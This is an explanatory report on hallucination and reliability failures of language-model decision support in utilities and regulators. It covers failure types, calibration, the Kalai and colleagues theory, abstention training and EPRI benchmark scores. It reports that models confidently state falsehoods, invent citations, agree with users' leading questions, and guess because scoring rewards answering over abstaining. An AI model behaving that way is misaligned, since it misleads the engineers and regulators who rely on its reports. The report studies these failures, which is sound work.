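# Hallucination and reliability failures of language-model decision support in utilities and other regulated public services

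## What are these tools, and what counts as a failure?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. It can answer questions, summarise documents and draft new ones. Utilities, their regulators and other public bodies use LLMs to search procedures, condense alarm logs and case files, prepare official documents and advise the public. In most of these uses, the LLM is part of a decision-support tool, meaning software whose output informs a decision that a person or another system makes.

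A hallucination is an output that presents as fact something false or something its claimed source does not support. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, warns in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) that without extra checking a hallucination may look no different from normal operation. Reliability failure is a wider term that covers any failure to give a correct, complete and repeatable output.

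### How the tools work

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats on the longer text. Suppose an engineer types "The relief valve on this boiler needs testing every". The model might give "year" a probability of 0.5 and "six" (as in "six months") 0.3, and spread the rest over other words, all without looking up the boiler. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that this kind of statistical prediction can produce accurate text but also text that is inaccurate or contradicts itself.

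The choice of token is also usually partly random. CISA, the US cyber security agency, and eight partner agencies explain in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that engineers build in randomness so that the same input does not always produce the same response. A tool that samples in proportion to the probabilities above would continue with "year" about half the time.

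A general model's training text stops at some date and seldom includes a particular company's switching procedures. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both gaps by finding relevant documents first and having the model answer from them. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on RAG, updated in December 2025, sets out the steps. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, often by measuring the angle between them as vectors, and ranks those passages by relevance. It then adds the best ones to the prompt, the text that the model receives. A companion page of *AI Insights* explains that in a working system the prompt usually also contains standing instructions,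 safeguards and the conversation history.

The model then still predicts tokens, since retrieval does not change how it works. The government lists a reduction in hallucinations among the benefits of retrieval, but warns that a model may still fabricate details to make a coherent answer when the search returns incomplete or contradictory sources.

### Controllers, forecasts and language models

Utilities relied on automation long before LLMs. Much of it sits in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical plant. An automatic controller follows rules that engineers wrote, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set limit. The same inputs give the same action, and the controller acts on the plant directly, without a person reading its output first. Engineers have settled methods for testing such software, which give them assurance, meaning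 evidence from testing, monitoring and audit that a system does what its makers claim. Ofgem contrasts this rule-based software with AI, whose probabilistic behaviour leaves a risk of outputs that no test has covered.

Forecasting models are more like LLMs, because they too deal in probabilities. A typical one estimates tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather, the day of the week and past consumption. Others predict storm damage or the time until a transformer fails. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Lucy Yu (2026), the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, found forecasting, asset performance and planning among the established uses of AI in electricity, but judged its application "partial rather than systemic". Her findings cover AI as a whole and do not show how widely LLMs are used.

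The next day's meter readings show how far off a demand forecast was, but no such measurement can test an LLM's answer about what a licence condition means. Somebody has to check the answer against the documents, and if nobody does, an error can go uncorrected for months.

CISA puts predictive machine-learning models mostly in the layers that run from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and LLMs mostly in the business networks above, where they may work on data exported from the plant. *Large Language Models*, an undated paper by staff of the US electricity company ComEd with references up to 2024, describes uses consistent with this, including extracting information from equipment manuals, summarising incident reports, sorting outage messages by type and location, and turning a plain-language question about reliability figures into a database query. The ComEd staff wanted LLMs to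 support grid operations, not control them directly. Whether an LLM stays in that supporting role depends on what the utility connects it to. An AI agent, which is software that can take actions as well as produce text, may use an LLM to choose those actions. It then does part of a controller's work without a controller's fixed rules.

### What makes a service regulated

The details vary by country, but energy in Great Britain shows the main features. A company needs a licence for certain activities, such as supplying electricity or running the local wires. A company that supplies a regulated service under a licence and answers to a regulator is called a licensee. Some licence conditions specify what the licensee must do, while others set a principle, such as treating customers fairly, and let it decide how to comply. Ofgem, the energy regulator, can fine a licensee up to 10% of its turnover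 for a breach, and the licensee cannot defend itself by saying that its AI caused the breach. A chatbot that misinforms customers about their rights may therefore put a licensee in breach of its licence, whereas an ordinary shop would have a complaint to settle.

The regulator also has a duty to give reasons for certain decisions. Section 42 of the *Utilities Act 2000* added to the Electricity Act 1989 a section headed "Reasons for decisions", which covers decisions including revoking a licence and changing its conditions. When the regulator changed the conditions of every electricity distribution licence from 1 April 2005, it published a *Notice of Reasons for Decisions* (2005) that tied the changes to a price control review on which it had consulted. Companies and consumer groups can check a decision against reasons of this kind. If an LLM helped to draft them and added a ground that nobody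 had considered, or left out a consultation response, the published reasons would not be the regulator's actual reasons.

Customers often cannot switch provider. Households in Great Britain can change their energy supplier but not the company that owns the cable in their street, and households in England cannot change their water company. Because these customers cannot move to a competitor, pressure to correct poor answers has to come from the regulator, from complaints or from the company itself.

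### The kinds of failure

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of failure | Utility example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | An answer gives a pump's maximum pressure as 16 bar. No manual, nameplate or record contains that figure. |
| Claim that its source does not support | An answer cites the gas-leak procedure for a rule that two engineers must attend. The procedure exists but sets no number. |
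| False or misattributed citation | A draft letter describes a real duty correctly and credits it to a licence condition on another subject. |
| Omission | A shift summary of 40 alarms leaves out the one from a failed backup battery. |
| Outdated rule | A chatbot quotes last year's compensation for a missed appointment. |
| Wrong calculation | A tool adds the outage minutes of three districts and returns 1,340 where the true sum is 1,430. |
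| Different answers to the same question | Two call handlers ask whether a customer on home dialysis qualifies for priority help. One gets "yes", the other "no". |
| Confidence that does not match accuracy | A tool marks every valve it identifies from a drawing as "high confidence", and a quarter of the identifications are wrong. |

These kinds of failure overlap, but it helps to distinguish them because each calls for a different check. A reviewer can catch a misattributed citation by opening the cited condition. That check won't catch an outdated rule, because the answer may match the old document word for word, so the reviewer also has to confirm that the document is still in force. Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. The reviewer has to go back to the 40 alarms to find the missing one.

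Some failures also come with false evidence. NIST notes that a model may support a wrong answer with invented citations or a tidy series of logical steps. The ComEd paper describes LLMs as error-prone in mathematics and cites tests on control-engineering problems in which they sometimes gave incorrect solutions with no clear sign that anything had failed. Both the description and the tests concern models from about 2024, so they show that the failure exists but are little guide to how common it is now.

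NIST prefers the word "confabulation" to "hallucination", and defines it as a system generating and confidently presenting false or erroneous content. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same exchange. In a footnote, NIST notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to a machine, which NIST treats as a risk in itself. A user who thinks of the system as a mind may also expect it to notice its own mistakes. The objection is fair, but it applies in part to "confabulation" too, since doctors use that word for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. "Hallucination" is still more common, and both Ofgem and CISA use it.

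### Four qualities that can come apart

"Is the tool reliable?" is too loose a question to test. Accuracy is the share of answers that are true. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the tool's source supports, whether or not the source is right. Consistency is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer in substance. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Confidence here means a number or a form of words attached to the answer, and nothing that the machine feels. If a tool is well calibrated, then among all the answers to which it attaches 90% confidence, about 90 in 100 are correct:

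P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration is thus a property of a batch of answers, and no single answer can show it.

A hypothetical water company builds a RAG tool over its rule book and tests it on 100 questions, asking each one ten times. The company has revised the rules behind 20 of the questions, but someone forgot to replace the old pages in the tool's library. One revision increased the notice customers must get before planned work from five days to ten. In all ten runs, the tool answers "five days" and cites the right paragraph of the outdated edition. It makes the same mistake with the other 19 revised rules and answers the remaining 80 questions correctly.

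The tool's faithfulness and consistency are both 100%, but its accuracy is 80%. If it attaches 95% confidence to every answer, its confidence is 15 points too high. If the company lowered the displayed figure to 80%, the tool would be perfectly calibrated on these questions but no more useful, because right and wrong answers would still show the same figure. Staff need a confidence figure that is lower for doubtful answers. The tool could then abstain on those by declining to answer or replying that the answer is not known.

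An answer can also be accurate but unfaithful. A model without the rule book might correctly answer "ten days" but cite a paragraph about meter readings, and a reader who looks up that paragraph will rightly distrust the answer. A summary can pass all four measures, being true, supported by its source, identical on every run and expressed with suitable confidence, and still omit an important line. Testers therefore have to measure completeness separately.

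### From wrong output to harm

A wrong answer causes harm only by passing through four steps: output, acceptance, decision and consequence. Suppose a tool's output is a summary of the maintenance records for a stretch of water main, and it omits a note that one valve has seized. The planner finds the summary clear, accepts it without opening the records, and decides on a repair plan that relies on the seized valve to stop the flow. The consequence is that the crew cannot shut off the water, the trench floods and the street spends an extra night without water. This could have been avoided if the planner had read the records, the plan had included a second valve, or the crew had tested the valve before digging. A fallback, the procedure or system that takes over when a tool fails, abstains or cannot be trusted, can likewise stop an error before it causes harm.

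When the output goes to another system, there may be no planner involved. In that case, whoever connected the two systems decided then to accept the output.

Judging any safeguard requires working out how many errors pass each step between a wrong answer and harm. In an invented example, a tool answers 1,000 questions a week and gets 50 wrong. Staff accept 40% of the wrong answers, or 20. A quarter of those, or five, change a decision, and one in five changed decisions does harm, so the company has one harmful event a week. In any such calculation, each rate applies only to the errors that passed the previous step.

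The rates also affect one another. NIST warns that as systems become more reliable, people may come to rely on them too much. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. If a better model halves the number of wrong answers to 25 a week, but staff trust it more and now accept 80% of those wrong answers, 20 errors still get through each week.

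## Why do language models state wrong answers with confidence?

An LLM produces right and wrong answers by the same calculation, so it can word both equally firmly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper, by three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, traces confident wrong answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and accurate. The researchers argue that pretraining creates false answers and that post-training fails to remove them because of how developers score models. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language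 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### From judging statements to writing them

The mathematical part rests on the idea that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. It considers a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors, and a model that learned from text containing only valid ones. The model gives each statement a probability, and its generation error is the total probability it gives to errors, which is also the share of its output that is false.

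The same model can act as a classifier. Make up a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Label a statement "valid" if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong labels is the classification error. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

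The proof treats each kind of mislabelling separately. When the classifier labels an error "valid", the model generates that error with probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

Now suppose the classifier labels valid statements "error" because the model gives each of them a probability of 1/E or less. If such statements are common in the training text, a model that fits the text must generate low-probability statements about as often. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that probability, and errors account for the rest. The term δ (delta), which allows for an imperfect fit, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output made up of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Pretraining tends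 to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling the probabilities above 1/E up or down.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns the probabilities of whole texts at one threshold, not the confidence attached to an answer.

When the model answers questions, V is the largest number of valid replies to any question and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. For example, a protection relay disconnects a circuit when the current passes a set value. Suppose the relay at one substation could have any of 200 settings and the training text never mentions which. A model that has no other clue and never replies "I don't know" gives each setting a probability of 1/200. This is just below the threshold of 1/199, so the classifier labels every reply an error and gets the valid half of the test wrong, an error rate of 0.5. V is 2, because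 both the true setting and "I don't know" are valid replies, E is 199, and δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/199, or about 0.99. Its actual error rate is 199/200, or 0.995.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list every fact that the training text lacks, but statisticians can estimate how much is missing. A method due to Alan Turing takes the share of items that have turned up exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues apply it to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

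generation error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In their illustration, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays that appear only once indicates how many others never appear, so the model's errors need not be on the ones that appear once.

The correction terms matter when the training set is small. Suppose 20% of relay settings appear once, each relay has 200 possible settings and there are 100 million examples. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.010 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.175 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing N rises to 0.90 and the bound gives no information. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so for large N the bound is nearly as tight as possible. They say follow-up measurements by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate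 the relationship.

These assumptions do not fully hold at a real utility. The theorem assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, but protection engineers constantly ask about their own substations, which public text rarely mentions. Many relay settings are kept in private records and never reach the training data. The settings are also not wholly arbitrary, because engineers calculate them from cable ratings and fault currents, so a model could narrow the range. It then gives a value that looks right for that type of relay but may be wrong for the particular one. A utility can avoid this problem by putting the setting record in the prompt, so that the model does not depend on its training text for the number.

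The theorem also sets no upper limit on errors about familiar facts. Books and articles tend to appear in many places online, yet LLMs have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. An LLM could likewise misstate a licence condition that hundreds of documents cite. Kalai and colleagues give letter-counting as another task to which LLMs are poorly suited, because they receive text as tokens, not letters.

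### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions. On this account, models still guess afterwards because most of the tests developers use to compare them give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model optimised for such a test should always answer.

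Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to report results, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a partly false answer.

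Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, though it made more than three times as many errors.

Whether rankings affect how finished models behave is harder to establish. Developers use scores to choose data and designs, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the 2025 analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, without separating them by experiment. Training experiments supply some of the missing evidence. In *TruthRL* (2025), a reward that treated abstention and false answers alike quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while a reward that distinguished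 them preserved it. This shows that the incentive can lead a model to answer instead of abstaining, but not how much of that behaviour in commercial models is due to the incentive.

Human ratings also help explain the confident tone. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and LLMs used as graders often miss subtle factual errors. A model can get a better rating by leaving out "probably", whether or not its answer is right.

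### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a threshold t, the confidence above which an answer is worth giving. A correct answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the probability of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

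With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 70% confidence in its answer would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 points by answering, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. Under ordinary grading, the same answer would average +0.7 points.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from answering when 70% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | Answer |
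| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which does not fit its own formula. The *Nature* version uses 3.)

Exam boards have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, because the harm an error does depends on its subject. They contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. They also want the main benchmarks to apply these penalties, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test that few leaderboards include.

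They tried the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA and a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. With no penalty mentioned in the questions, the safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have had a reason to leave the safeguard out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. (At zero the system chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

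The models adjusted to the penalty much less well on their own. They abstained more as it rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. A system that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. SimpleQA is a hard test and the researchers used default settings, so the numbers will not carry over to a utility's questions. Still, a company that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a tool's instructions should not assume that the tool will apply that threshold accurately.

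### Faulty questions and missing documents

The once-only result explains errors about facts that the training text lacks. Many errors in office work come instead from the question or the material supplied with it. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates errors caused by unclear or misleading prompts from those that arise inside the model, because the remedies differ.

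A model may state a wrong answer when a prompt contains a false premise. Suppose a planner asks when the company replaced the second transformer at a substation that has only one. In ordinary writing, a date follows a question like that, so the model may supply one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) sets out a test for related situations, with questions about fabricated things, events after the model's training ended, and material the testers withheld. A good answer in these cases is a correction or a request for the missing information, but such a request scores zero under binary grading.

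A question can also reveal the answer the user hopes to hear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters demonstrably prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree. If an engineer asks "The limit is 16 bar, isn't it?", the wording makes "yes" more likely. The neutral question "What is the limit?" would be a better check.

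Missing input is especially hard to spot because a summary of an unread file can look like any other summary. A scanned inspection report, for instance, may contain only images, and the software may pass none of its text to the model. The user sees the file attached to the conversation and assumes the summary comes from it. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of tools that pull data from medical studies, found reports of this kind of failure in research up to 2024. Some models made up the number of participants when details were missing from the input. Models tuned on randomised trials also invented trial details when given papers about other types of study. A tool tuned on completed inspection forms could fail similarly on a half-empty form.

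Models can also go wrong when their source documents contradict one another. If a search returns both the 2023 and the 2026 edition of a procedure, the model needs a rule about which one prevails, and the prompt may not contain one. The answer may then follow the wrong edition or mix the two. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on grid puzzles, chess and computer-terminal tasks in which the true state is known and explicit rules specify how to resolve conflicting information. Leading models made few errors about what they could observe directly, but still made errors about facts from earlier in a task and about the results of actions. Longer reasoning seldom improved results in every area.

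Memory errors can also occur with long inputs. If a year of alarm logs exceeds a model's input limit, the software has to cut or condense them and may drop the entry about the seized valve. Even if everything fits, the model still has to connect details that are far apart. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), a position paper mainly about training incentives, lists loss of context and failed retrieval alongside those incentives as likely causes of hallucination. Better scoring would not restore missing text, but it could make a model more likely to report that text is missing.

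### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several theorists have argued that no LLM can ever be free of hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) represent the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and count any mismatch between a model and that function as a hallucination. They prove that LLMs cannot learn all computable functions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, for any set of models a program could list, there is some computable truth on which all of them fail. Other proofs reach a similar conclusion. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one by Banerjee and colleagues that links detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop,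 which no program can do for every possible program.

These proofs concern a general problem solver that faces every possible question. They do not show how often a tool will be wrong about gas-safety procedures, or that it must ever be wrong about them. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the broad claim that hallucination is unavoidable. Their program answers from a stored table and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is right, the program never hallucinates. Their lower bound allows for this, because such a program does not imitate the distribution of ordinary text and so has a large δ. Its confidence in its answers can still be well calibrated.

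Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem that calibrated language models must hallucinate should be read similarly carefully. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem's framework defines truth only by the training documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Both statements can be true, since a system that must always answer will make errors on unanswerable questions that it could avoid by abstaining. But a system could also avoid every error by never answering, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how large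 a class of questions a system can answer with guaranteed correctness while abstaining on the rest.

For a utility, much depends on how well the tool separates questions it can answer from those it cannot. If staff ask 1,000 questions and the company's documents don't answer 150 of them, a tool that always answers will get nearly all of those 150 wrong. A tool that abstains on 100 of the 150 will get at most 50 of them wrong, but it may also abstain on some of the 850 questions it could have answered, which staff then have to look up.

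*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct rebuttal of the OpenAI paper, denies that a model can make this separation at all. It argues that an LLM cannot detect when its output lacks a basis in fact, so "I don't know" is just another pattern of words that training has attached to certain prompts. The argument identifies a real weakness, consistent with the poor scores at high penalties, but other evidence conflicts with its claim that models lack this ability entirely. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites earlier experiments in which larger models gave reasonably calibrated answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions, and the double-answer safeguard removed about two-thirds of Gemini's errors without any outside source of truth. Models evidently have some usable information about their own reliability, but that information is incomplete, since some errors passed the safeguard.

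Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that users would not put up with a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries, a share it calls conservative. Kalai and colleagues never measured the share for everyday questions, and their 20% figure for birthdays is an illustration. The objection is also weaker in a control room, where an engineer who gets no answer can open the manual.

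### Training models to abstain

Researchers have also built the penalty into training. Many use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces a group of answers to the same question, software scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. *TruthRL* shows that ordinary scoring fails when one answer is false and the other is "I don't know", because if both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. If abstention scores 0 instead, training favours it over the false answer. *TIAR* (2026), citing 2025 work by Wei and colleagues, reports that rewards with three levels (correct, abstain, wrong) reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%.

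Penalising errors with a fixed reward can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for an error, and the model began to abstain too much early in training. On a hard question, most groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, so the abstentions score higher. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and learning stops, even on questions that the model could have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to penalising errors. Training may therefore fail to produce the behaviour that would score best under the rule.

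Newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, estimates the chance of success on each question and gives a smaller reward for abstaining when that chance is high. It also changes the reward during training to guard against collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between accuracy and errors, so someone still has to decide how many unanswered questions to accept for each error prevented.

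Alternatively, the model can answer and state its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues (2025) combine a reward for correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An answer given at 90% confidence incurs a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The reward for correctness must have more weight than the Brier score, because a model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes Damani and colleagues' method as the closest to its own repair.

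## How often are they wrong on the questions utilities ask?

For electricity, the main evidence comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body. EPRI (2025) reported that leading LLMs answered 83–86% of its multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, the top ones scored only 46–71% on expert-level questions.

### How EPRI built its test

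Ninety-four power-sector experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics for EPRI's test, drawing on public sources that included EPRI's own reports. The test has three phases (EPRI Journal, 2026). In Phase 1, a model answers multiple-choice questions from its training alone. In Phase 2, it answers the same questions but may search the web. In Phase 3, it writes short answers to a subset of the questions, which EPRI rewrote without the answer options. Each model went through each phase three times. Inspect, a program created by the UK AI Security Institute, graded the answers, and EPRI kept the option of expert review for difficult or high-stakes items.

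Some of the scores give more weight to harder questions. According to EPRI's slides for a November 2025 meeting, *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a question for an early-career engineer counts once, one for an experienced engineer twice and one for a specialist three times. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions right, 70% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It has answered 70% of all the questions correctly, but its weighted score is (90 + 2 × 70 + 3 × 50)/6, or about 63%.

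The slides give weighted scores for four models, each the median of three runs. The open questions in this comparison allowed web search.

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open questions with web search | Fall from multiple choice with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
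| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 points |

The average drop is 26.5 points, which fits the 27 points in EPRI's December announcement. The slides don't state whether the 88% covers all the multiple-choice questions or only the subset that EPRI rewrote. If it covers them all, part of the drop could come from which questions EPRI chose to rewrite.

The open-question scores in the table range from 52% to 67% across all difficulty levels, while the announcement gives 46–71% for expert-level questions alone. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported that GPT-5 got 63% of the hardest open questions right and four other models between 46% and 59%, which puts its top score eight points below EPRI's. The EPRI Journal describes Phase 3 runs with and without web search, so the two expert-level ranges may come from different runs, but neither source explains the gap. In both accounts,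 the best model failed more than a quarter of the expert-level questions.

### Why the open questions went so much worse

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions account for little of the fall. If each question has four options and a model picks at random whenever it doesn't have the answer, a score of 88% means it had the answer to about 84% of the questions and guessed on the other 16%, getting a quarter of those right. Without the lucky guesses, its score would be only four points lower.

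The options also show what kind of answer is expected, and a model that could not recall a transformer's temperature limit may still recognise that three of the four figures are implausible. An open answer can also fail by leaving out something in the expert's answer. Software can match a chosen letter exactly but has to judge whether two differently worded explanations agree, so grading errors may have widened or narrowed the 27-point gap. Still, an engineer with a real question doesn't have four options to offer, so the open scores are the better guide to how a tool would perform at work.

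Web search made little difference. The announcement gives the gain as 2–4%, but the slides show no gain for Grok 4, one point for GPT-5 and Gemini, and four for Claude. EPRI warns that a search can also bring back irrelevant or misleading pages, so an average gain of one point could mean that search corrected 30 answers and spoiled 10 or so. The small gain is a little surprising, since the experts wrote the questions from public sources. All four models ended on 88%, which may be near the highest achievable score if some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. EPRI's figures aren't enough to tell. They also cover only searches of the open web, and searching a utility's own manuals might help much more or much less.

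EPRI also tested open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A utility can run one on its own computers and keep its documents in-house. In the November slides, Llama 4 scored 80% and GPT OSS 76% on multiple choice. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) puts the top open-weight models at about 81%, a few points behind the leaders. Neither source gives their scores on open questions. The four proprietary models had near-identical multiple-choice scores but differed by up to 15 points on open questions, so a utility can't assume that an open-weight model close to the leaders on the first test would stay close on the second.

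All these scores are for models from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. EPRI now adds new models to a live page, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*. As of July 2026, the page's written findings showed the same pattern, with strong results on standard questions, weaker ones on open and expert-level questions, and a slight gain from search. The written findings included no scores, so anyone who needs a current figure for a particular model has to look in the hub's interactive chart.

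### What an accuracy score leaves out

EPRI's headline results give the share of answers that were right, without distinguishing among confident wrong answers, hedged wrong answers and "I don't know". A tool that gets 33 of 100 questions wrong scores 67%, and so does one that gets 3 wrong and abstains on 30. The shortfall from 100% may include abstentions and incomplete answers, so it is not a hallucination rate.

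EPRI reports how much each model's overall score varied across three runs, which is useful for ranking models but gives a limited view of consistency. A model could score 67% three times by failing the same third of the questions each time or by failing a different third. If it failed the same questions, asking again would never expose an error. If the failures changed between runs, two call handlers with the same question would often get different answers.

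The models also did not have to work from a utility's own documents. The questions were based on public sources, some of which may have been in the models' training data, unlike a company's private records. EPRI plans to test retrieval-based assistants and then run pilots with member utilities. It expects the largest gains to come from combining general models with utility data and tools. EPRI has an interest in this forecast because it is developing a retrieval assistant for its own research library and a language model for the energy sector.

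The EPRI Journal draws some practical advice from the results. Utilities should begin with uses in which errors are easy to detect and do little harm, and should require human oversight for safety and compliance work. It lists drafting, summarising and answering questions as suitable first uses. Summarising fits that description poorly, because omissions are hard to spot. (The article discloses that Microsoft Copilot produced its first draft, which an EPRI expert then edited and checked.)

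Another benchmark, *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), has 1,371 questions about running a power grid: 343 on dispatch (deciding which plants generate and how much), 354 on monitoring, 333 on restarting a grid after a total blackout and 341 general questions. It grades answers on factuality, logic, expression, stability, security and fairness, using 24 detailed measures. EPRI's headline scores do not cover stability. However, *ElecBench* mixes true/false, multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A model that guesses gets half of the true/false questions right, so a single average over all three types would be hard to interpret.

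### Drawings, grid models and relay settings

Much engineering work starts from a drawing or a data file. EPRI says the question sets in its transmission programme may later include calculations and images. Sean McGuinness, of EPRI's European arm, tested four unnamed commercial chatbots on both in 2024. The scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

All four models could pull the main facts from a 22-page substation specification, but they had more trouble with diagrams. None could consistently tell how the busbars, the conductors that join the circuits in a substation, were arranged. Two models read the ratings of the measuring equipment correctly. Another returned a valid identifier that belonged to a different line, and gave details of a 110 kV device when McGuinness had asked about a 400 kV one. He reports that no model hallucinated in this test, meaning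 that none made up a value. Under the wider definition used here, a real value attached to the wrong line is also a hallucination, since the drawing doesn't support it. This error may be harder to spot than an invented value, because a reviewer who searches the drawing for the number will find it.

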